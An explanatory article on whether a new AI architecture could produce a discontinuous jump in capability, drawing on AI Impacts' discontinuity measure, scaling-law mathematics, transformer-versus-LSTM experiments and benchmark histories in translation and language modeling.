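# Whether a New Architecture Could Cause a Discontinuous Jump in AI Capability

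## What a discontinuous jump would be

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers tune it on examples until its output is good enough, rather than writing out its rules. A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way those operations connect. The leading language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, share an architecture from 2017 called the transformer. Well-informed people disagree about whether another design could lift AI capability abruptly above its trend or would just add one more increment to steady progress. Some of the disagreement is about AI, and some arises because people use the word "jump" for quite different things.

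### Architecture, compute and error

Comparing the transformer with the design it displaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory), shows what an architecture changes. An LSTM reads text one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. To produce "are" rather than "is" in the sentence "The keys that my brother left on the kitchen table are missing," it has to keep the plural "keys" in its memory through eight intervening words. A transformer has an operation called attention, which lets it draw on "keys" directly when it produces the word after "table". Because no position depends on a memory passed from the one before it, a transformer can also process all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips well.

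Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 FLOP in twelve days of continuous use.

That spending lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Perplexity measures the same error on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3.0, and a perplexity of 10 to a loss of about 2.3.

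When models of the same general build are plotted by loss against training compute, the points tend to fall close to a smooth line, called the scaling curve. In a hypothetical case where every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth, a model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.7 with ten times the compute and about 2.4 with a hundred times. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a 2021 exchange with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that such lines had held over eight or nine factors of ten, which made him confident about the next couple but not about ten more.

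Developers also find better methods, which act much like extra compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from the methods in use. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky imagined a successor to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, built two years later for ten times the money. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms doubled in efficiency every 16 months. Over two years, that is a gain of about 2.8 times, which multiplied by ten is close to the thirtyfold increase Yudkowsky settled on.

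### Measuring a jump in years

The usual measure of a discontinuity comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. AI Impacts says a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

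AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, it shows no discontinuity when a field stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day.

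AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which applied the measure to historical cases from ship sizes to superconductors, called jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress "moderate" and anything above that "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it. Only ten events in the collection were both large and robust. The investigation excluded the first appearance of a thing, because going from zero to one scooter of a given brand on the first day of production would count as infinitely many years of progress without being interesting.

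Measuring a jump this way takes judgment as well as arithmetic, because someone has to decide what the old trend was. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the same data are fitted to a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The ten-year bar is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. At one doubling every 16 months, ten years of better algorithms comes to seven and a half doublings, a factor of about 180. An architecture that cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third, overnight, would equal a little over two years of progress. That would startle the industry but still fall far short of "moderate", so the size of a claimed jump in AI is more informative than its label. AI Impacts itself used the label more loosely in one place, for a 2007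 step in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of progress.

### Speed, surprise and new designs

Progress can be very fast without any jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth like that of the world economy over the last 10,000 years. On the scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems to come out of nowhere, yet a single hyperbolic curve fits the whole record. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. That forecast doesn't require a break in the trend, and neither does a feedback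 loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to AI Impacts, such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it might feel like one from the outside.

Regular progress can also astonish people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, in a world that can measure this only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognizable, though the rate of growth is the same. Surprise is therefore only weak evidence of a discontinuity, because it also depends on what people were watching.

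A new design can continue the old performance trend, just as performance can jump without a new design. The first case is the one most often mistaken for a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, turned a whole field toward deep learning. AI Impacts nevertheless estimated that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of trend, though it had only two years of earlier contest results from which to estimate that trend. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) predicts that whatever replaces today's language models will also continue the existing trend. It says that developers have turned to new paradigms when scaling the old one stopped improving results, and that progress has then resumed from where it left off, at about the same rate.

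Conversely, a small change in design could, at least in principle, produce a large change in performance. In a 2021 discussion with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques and yet broke the trend in Go. Shulman interpreted the case differently, pointing out that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software and that an analysis of the earlier trend was a large part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to win.

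### Which metric

Whether a technology made a discontinuous jump depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons are the extreme example. AI Impacts found that they increased the energy released per unit of weight by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but it found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence for that was weak. Even a cotton gin can be measured in many ways, including output per worker per day, the cost of cleaning cotton and the number of injured workers, and these need not change together.

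AI progress can be measured in at least four ways. Loss is the smoothest measure and the easiest to forecast, but almost nobody outside the field cares about it for its own sake. Benchmark scores, meaning results on fixed sets of test questions, are closer to what people want. Practical ability, such as finding a bug or translating a contract, is closer still. Economic effect is the furthest from loss and depends on much besides the technology. People disagree about how closely each measure tracks the next. Yudkowsky told Shulman that he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-3's successor scored as predicted on benchmarks and still did not seem much smarter in conversation. Shulman replied that people's impressions of how sensible a model sounds had tracked the benchmarks well, and that he expected this to continue.

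A jump in AI capability can be completely invisible in economic output. If regulators take years to approve self-driving cars, an overnight breakthrough in driving software will raise output only gradually. Christiano nonetheless uses output for his best-known test. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects a complete four-year period in which it doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Because this prediction is about the whole economy, it could hold even if a new architecture departed sharply from the loss curve.

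### The gradual view and the jump view

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the standard statement of the gradual view. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world a great deal. Shulman similarly thinks that measured software progress has not been drastically jumpy, in the sense of ten years' gains arriving in one. In a discussion with Shulman and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra added that the past trend already includes the transformer architecture, so anyone who extends the trend is already counting on future inventions of that size. The gradual view is compatible with rapid change. Shulman thinks that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in less than a year. Christiano is also not certain of the gradual view, and Astral Codex Ten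 reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The jump view holds that a single discovery could put capability far above the trend, though its defenders hold it for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks that for some possible designs, a small modification yields a large gain in ability, as he believes happened between chimpanzees and humans. The writer Gwern Branwen emphasizes the difference between measures of progress, since loss may fall along a straight line while the abilities that matter appear without warning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, expects the decisive system to differ in kind from today's language models and to do little of note until shortly before it does nearly everything.

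When Yudkowsky asked what would count against the gradual view, Shulman named huge kinks in the loss graphs for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer's, not from more spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, but he doubted that a sharp drop in loss would take anything very much bigger than the transformer.

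### What a jump requires

A new architecture would have to meet several conditions at once to produce a jump in what AI can do. The gain has to be large. A design that reaches the same loss with three-quarters of the compute equals less than seven months of ordinary algorithmic progress at the 16-month rate, and would not stand out from the trend. The architecture also has to arrive without weaker early versions. If a half-working version has been available for three years and rival teams have been improving it, much of the gain is already part of the trend by the time the finished design appears.

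Lower loss then has to turn into new abilities, since a model can predict text measurably better and still fail the same tasks. The compute to exploit the design also has to exist already. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which the large developers have now done. Idle or easily redirected hardware is not enough by itself, however. AI Impacts judges that the ability to run a new system on a great many machines may amplify an existing discontinuity, but finds it hard to see how it could create one, since each machine would only be running a slightly better program than before.

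## How a new architecture moves the scaling curve

The gain from a new architecture can depend on how much compute its user has. A design that saves a university lab nothing might cut a large developer's training bill by 99 percent. The reason lies in the shape of the scaling curve, which researchers usually write as

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A sets the scale of the loss above that floor, and the exponent a sets how quickly that loss shrinks as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the loss above the floor forms a straight line with steepness a. Exponents for language models are small. With an exponent of 0.08, halving the loss above the floor takes almost 6,000 times the compute.

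### Shift, slope and ceiling

Some changes lower A without changing the exponent. The old and new lines are then parallel, so the new design saves the same factor of compute at every scale. For example, if the exponent is 0.08 and a change cuts the loss above the floor by a tenth, the old design would need 3.7 times the compute to match the new one, whether the new one is trained with 10^15 FLOP or 10^25. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured a small gain of this kind in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Giving a standard transformer more layers for its width saved a factor of about 1.08 in compute at every budget they tried.

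Other changes raise the exponent, which makes the new line steeper than the old one. The gap between them widens as compute grows, so the gain is scale-dependent, and a single number such as "three times more efficient" is accurate at only one compute budget.

A new architecture can also remove a limit on how much compute a developer can use. An LSTM processes one word at a time, so its training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and extra chips can't shorten it. Developers can process many texts at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, pointed out that memory limits how many when the texts are long. Transformers don't have to process one word at a time during training, and the first ones set a new record for translation quality after as little as twelve hours on eight chips. However,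 attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for that operation.

A ceiling of this sort may not show up on a scaling curve, because the curve measures the number of arithmetic operations, not how long they take. Two designs could lie on the same line even if one of them is impractical beyond 10^20 FLOP because a larger run would take decades.

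### The gain from a steeper slope

Take an old design with exponent a and a new one with a larger exponent b. They share a floor, and their curves cross at some compute C0, where both have the same loss R above the floor. With compute C the old design reaches R × (C/C0)^(−a). With compute C′ the new design reaches R × (C′/C0)^(−b). The two losses are equal when

C′/C0 = (C/C0)^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is the old design's compute divided by the new one's, C/C′, which comes to

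f(C) = (C/C0)^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the power is zero and nothing grows. If a is 0.08, b is 0.10 and the curves cross at 10^14 FLOP, the power is 0.2, and the gain develops like this:

| Compute with the old design (FLOP) | Compute with the new design for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 2.5 |
| 10^19 | 10^18 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 |

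A team that tests this design in runs of 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP sees gains by factors of about 1.6 and 2.5. That looks like an ordinary improvement, and careless tuning could easily cancel it. Below 10^14 FLOP, the new design is worse than the old one. The team could predict a gain by a factor of 100 from these small tests only by fitting the slopes and trusting them to hold across eight more factors of ten in compute.

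The formula starts from the old design's budget. A developer who switches designs and still spends 10^24 FLOP does even better, because the new model matches an old-design model trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 316 times as much compute.

Whether this design causes a jump may depend as much on when it is discovered as on the exponents. If researchers find it when the largest training runs use 10^14 FLOP, it gives no gain at first, and its advantage grows year by year as budgets rise, without a jump. If they find it when the largest runs use 10^24 FLOP, the hundredfold gain is available immediately. At the 16-month doubling time Shulman cited, that gain equals almost nine years of algorithmic progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI may arrive, says that a method that gives a threefold gain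 today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later.

### What the transformer gained over the LSTM

The most direct measurement of such effects is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A November 2026 revision changed many of the paper's numbers, so older summaries quote different ones. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and asked which inventions could account for that gain.

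One study began with ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a system and retrain it to measure that part's effect. The test model was a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The study compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain from a single change came from rescaling the numbers that flow through the network before each block of operations instead of after it, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking word positions gave 1.44. A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5 percent.

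The gains from individual changes also did not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four parts changed back to roughly their 2017 state. Based on separate ablations, they expected it to need 3.55 times the compute of the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times. They compare ablating a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do far worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

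The modern transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer only about 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for improvements they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplying all four gains gives about 76, which is lower than 22,000 by a factor of 290.

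Differences in slope could explain most of that shortfall. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Putting the modern transformer and LSTM exponents into the formula gives a power of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At a loss below 5.3, the measured gap had already widened to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the compute of the largest models of 2017, it reaches about 77-fold.

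Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the scaling lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute differently between model size and training data, which requires no new architecture. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that model size and training data should grow about equally. Improvements that don't depend on scale contribute a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate the team set out to explain.

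Because these factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms. The logarithm of 352 is 72 percent of the logarithm of 3,360, so one change of architecture produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that could be explained. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, however, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of Moore's law would bring in hardware.

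Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in bursts, with long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. The 72 percent figure fits that description and is the best quantitative support for the jump view from language modeling. But it describes a single transition, so it can't establish how often bursts occur.

### How solid the extrapolation is

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment used around 10^17 FLOP, so the lines extend about five orders of magnitude past the last data point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, criticized an earlier version of the paper for this, and added that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the result is to the slopes by making the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping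 the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured. The total gain at 2023 compute then ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every variant, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. It seems reasonable to trust that result and to treat the total of 3,360 as a rough guess within a range of about two orders of magnitude.

The LSTM result is less certain than the transformer result. The transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues had found, but almost nobody has studied how to scale up LSTMs, and the LSTM baseline here had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a two-layer version, which did worse at every size and had a flatter slope. This suggests that using one layer did not put small LSTMs at a disadvantage, but large ones might make better use of depth.

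Tuning could matter more, because the team searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) but left most other settings fixed. It tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for each architecture, and it acknowledges that a thorough search at every scale might improve the LSTM's slope. Researchers have not spent years learning to tune this LSTM design. Chen and colleagues found a small modification of the transformer that improves the exponent, but the improvement vanished when they trained the modified model with the standard transformer's settings. If poor settings can hide a real difference in slope, they can presumably also create a false one.

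The 77-fold figure for 2017 is also not a reliable measure of that year's jump, because it compares the new architecture with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. According to *Attention Is All You Need*, researchers were already using attention together with recurrent networks in many tasks by 2017, so the best system a developer could have replaced that year was better than the plain LSTM, by an amount these experiments don't measure. A full 77-fold jump would equal more than eight years of progress at 16 months per doubling, close to what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity.

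Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. It also points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with gains that appear only as compute grows.

### Whether other architectures change the slope

Before the transformer took over, the best evidence was that architecture does not affect the slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to measure how error falls as the training set grows. For language, they compared two- and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a considerably different internal structure. All of them had an exponent of about 0.066, to within 1 percent. In speech recognition,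 two systems with very different designs both had an exponent of about 0.30. Changing the optimizer in another language experiment lowered the error by around 5 percent but barely changed the exponent.

Hestness and colleagues concluded that if better designs only shift the curve, researchers can compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones. The design in the table above could not exist under that condition, and any lab could recognize a great architecture from small, inexpensive experiments.

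However, their comparison measured error against the amount of data rather than compute, and it included no transformers, which were six months old at the time. Both language designs were recurrent, and even the speech system with attention contained LSTM layers. The study therefore shows only that variations within a family tend to share a slope. The results of Gundlach and colleagues agree with this, since the retro and modern transformers have almost the same exponent and changing the optimizer made little difference to it.

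The exponent can change, however, from one architecture family to another. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The models had to predict the next fraction of a second of sound. Measured against compute, the exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers. Halving the loss above the floor would therefore take 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. The transformer's loss started higher but fell faster, so the LSTM was the better choice at small sizes. Both designs approached the same floor, which suggests that the floor depends on the data rather than the model, and supports the gain formula's assumption of a shared floor.

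Two groups, working with different data, both found a steeper slope for the transformer, but their estimates of how much steeper differ considerably. Droppo and Elibol's exponents give a power of 0.15 in the gain formula, so the advantage grows 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, it grows 1.9-fold. Over nine tenfold increases, the advantage grows about 23-fold at the first rate and about 330-fold at the second. Differences between speech and text may explain the gap. It may also matter that Droppo and Elibol gave their larger LSTMs more layers, which Gundlach and colleagues did not.

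A likely cause of the LSTM's weaker performance is that it has to store everything it has read in a memory of fixed size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text in stretches of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on the later ones. Memory can't fully explain the gap Gundlach and colleagues found, because they used stretches of only 128 tokens, where a short memory should hurt less. However, their training procedure carried corrections back through only 32 steps of the LSTM at a time, which may have made its memory worse than necessary.

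Recurrence in itself doesn't seem to flatten the slope. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that developers can train in parallel. They did 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far beyond the experiments with old LSTMs. At the standard ratio of data to model size, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. (These can't be compared with the exponents above, because the researchers fitted the curves without a floor, which makes exponents smaller.) The xLSTM models had the lower loss at every budget, and the gap looks mostly like a parallel shift. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, but the company would have had little reason to seek nearly equal slopes.

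The xLSTM result fits the gradual view rather well. xLSTM is a recurrent network that fixes the old LSTM's problems, and it handles text in a fundamentally different way from a transformer. Its scaling line is somewhat lower than the transformer's but has almost the same slope.

Chen and colleagues, at New York University and Q Labs, got a steeper scaling line than the standard transformer's by starting training with fewer layers and adding copies of the middle layers partway through. They tuned each variant separately so that differences in tuning would not be mistaken for differences in slope. Compared with a standard transformer, the method reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss was slightly below the predicted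 curve.

At 10^25 FLOP, the scale of a modern training run, Chen and colleagues project a factor of 2.7. At one doubling every 16 months, that is just under two years of progress. Over the range of compute that developers can reach, a slightly steeper scaling curve may help no more than a good parallel shift, although in the long run a better exponent beats any fixed multiplier. A jump would require a difference in slope closer to the one between the transformer and the LSTM, and the curves would have to cross far below the compute budgets of the time.

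### The choice of baseline

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to state how fast algorithms improve. In the worked example, suppose that researchers invent the new design and nothing after it, while developers raise their budgets from 10^19 to 10^24 FLOP. The efficiency gain, measured by the compute that the old design would need for the same loss, rises from about 18-fold to 316-fold. A graph of this gain would show steady algorithmic progress over those years, even though researchers invented nothing new during them.

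Gundlach and colleagues show the same thing with realistic numbers. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with compute. But the same models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, so yearly progress by that measure is zero.

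The estimate of zero progress against dense transformers assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models is the same at every compute budget. Forethought cites two studies that contradict this. One estimates a 7-fold gain over dense transformers at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, the series would show some progress against dense transformers too. Any rate of algorithmic progress still needs to be stated with its baseline and compute budget.

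This weakens Cotra's argument that a trend which already includes the transformer accounts for future inventions of that size. The argument works if the trend consists of many separate inventions. But if much of the measured progress since 2017 came from the transformer's advantage growing with budgets, a smooth trend is evidence that compute grew smoothly, and much weaker evidence about how regularly big inventions arrive. The 16-month doubling time is ambiguous in the same way, so converting a gain into "years of progress" gives only a rough sense of its size.

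## How the transformer's arrival showed up in benchmark trends

Researchers had been publishing scores on the same tests for years before the transformer arrived, so its effect should be visible in those scores, though how visible depends on the test. In machine translation, the transformer immediately set records with relatively little training compute. In language modeling, LSTMs kept the lead on one of the main benchmarks for more than a year afterward. Language understanding scores rose sharply in 2018, but the transformer was not the main reason.

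### Translation

Researchers usually score translation systems with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one. *Attention Is All You Need* compared two sizes of transformer with earlier systems on standard English-to-German and English-to-French tests. In the table below, an ensemble is a group of separately trained models that produce one translation together.

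| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
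| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The large transformer beat the best earlier single model by 2.4 points in German and 1.2 in French. Over the previous nine months or so, since the release of Google's recurrent system, GNMT, the best single-model score had risen by 1.4 points in German and 0.6 in French. By that very short trend, the transformer delivered a bit over a year of progress at once.

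The savings in compute look more dramatic. The small transformer beat the best ensemble in German with a twenty-third of the ensemble's training compute, and the large one beat the best ensemble in French with about a fiftieth.

These figures came up in the 2021 discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on compute, and Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have counted. Christiano estimated the transformer's compute saving at roughly 100-fold for German translation and 10-fold for French, and granted that gains of this size were evidence against his view. He expects such gains to shrink as a field gets more crowded, and guessed that by 2021 the largest possible saving in translation was already below tenfold.

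One reader of the discussion recalculated the compute saving from the same published figures and got anything from no speedup to more than 300-fold, depending on the method. Much of the apparent saving comes from comparing the transformer with ensembles, which use compute very inefficiently. The gain in BLEU points per FLOP is about ten times smaller when the transformer is compared with single models. But points per FLOP is also a poor measure, because each extra point takes more compute than the last, so the small transformer scores about six times better than the large one.

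The reader then tried to account for diminishing returns, using the gains older systems got from ensembling and transformers got from size. This gave a speedup of about 5 times for German and 100 to 300 times for French, reversing Christiano's ordering. The answer is unstable because the compute needed for an extra point depends heavily on the language. In the table, seven times the compute raised the transformer's score by 1.1 points in German and 3.7 in French.

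The most reliable comparison is probably with the best earlier single model, an LSTM with a mixture of experts. The small transformer beat it on German translation with a sixth of the compute, and the large one beat it on French with a fifth. Matching its scores would presumably have taken even less compute, and these reductions already exceed Christiano's factor of four.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI arrived at a higher, much-quoted figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on the French test with 61 times less compute. The transformer accounts for only part of that gain, because the three years between the two systems also brought other improvements, including the addition of attention to recurrent networks.

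### Language modeling

The longest record in language modeling comes from a tiny benchmark. Penn Treebank has 923,000 words of training text, according to *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (2016), and WikiText-2, which researchers introduced as an alternative, has about 2.1 million. Both measure perplexity, so lower scores are better. These are some of the notable Penn Treebank results:

| Year | Model | Perplexity |
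|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 |
| 2016 | LSTM, 24 million parameters | 73.2 |
| 2017 | Tuned LSTM, 24 million parameters | 58.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM, 24 million parameters | 57.3 |
| 2018 | AWD-LSTM-DOC | 52.4 |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 55.4 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 |

The steepest improvement before GPT-2 came in the summer of 2017, just after the transformer appeared, but the transformer did not cause it. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, July 2017) showed how much performance researchers had been losing by tuning LSTMs badly. Its LSTM scored 58.3, while one of the same size had scored 73.2 the year before. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings chosen for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2.

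A month later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) introduced the AWD-LSTM, an ordinary three-layer LSTM with much stronger regularization, meaning measures that stop a network from memorizing its training text. The main one was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The comparison tables in *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) list its scores as 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2. In September, *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) improved both records again by continuing to adjust an LSTM's parameters as it processed the test text.

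Transformers did not quickly take the lead on the Penn Treebank benchmark, where lower scores are better. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) lists a score of 55.4 for Transformer-XL, a 2019 transformer designed for long texts, and 52.4 for an LSTM from 2018.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, used Penn Treebank results in 2021 to argue for the gradual view. He found that progress had been roughly smooth since at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models were coming out. He allowed that progress might have been faster after 2017 than before, but his data went back only to about 2013. GPT-3 broke the trend on his chart, though not by a shocking amount. He thought the field would have reached GPT-3's score one or two years later at the ordinary pace.

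Progress was smooth through 2018, but this is weak evidence about transformers because LSTMs set most of the records in that period. It does show that a field can sustain a trend for a while by improving an old design.

The size of the later break depends on where the old trend ends. Converted from perplexity to loss, the LSTM scores in the table fell by about 0.10 a year between 2014 and 2018. GPT-2 was 0.38 below the best of them, which puts it about three years ahead of that trend, and GPT-3 was more than seven years ahead. If GPT-2 counts as part of the trend, the average fall from 2014 to 2019 is 0.18 a year, and GPT-3 is just under two years ahead. That agrees with Barnett's estimate. (Counting LSTMs that used dynamic evaluation would shrink the gap of seven years, perhaps to five.)

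Neither number isolates the effect of the architecture, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also vastly larger than the LSTMs, and OpenAI trained them on web text rather than on Penn Treebank. The break therefore reflects more data and more money as well as a better design. Gwern also objected to Barnett's chart on the grounds that perplexity does not predict which abilities a model will have.

Transformers had more data to learn from on WikiText-103, a benchmark about 50 times the size of WikiText-2. An LSTM scored 48.7 on it in 2016, and by early 2018 an LSTM with two kinds of added memory had reached 29.9. That autumn, Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli of Facebook reached 18.7 with a transformer. Measured in loss, this half-year improvement was about as large as the LSTMs' improvement over the previous fifteen months. The step is visible on this benchmark, but it put the transformer less than a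 year ahead of trend.

### Language understanding

In 2018 two transformers set new records on tests of language comprehension. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June, scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, up from a previous best of 68.9. Google's BERT reached 80.5 in October. On SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, BERT raised the record by 1.5 points to 93.2. On a harder version that includes unanswerable questions, it raised the record by 5.1 points to 83.1.

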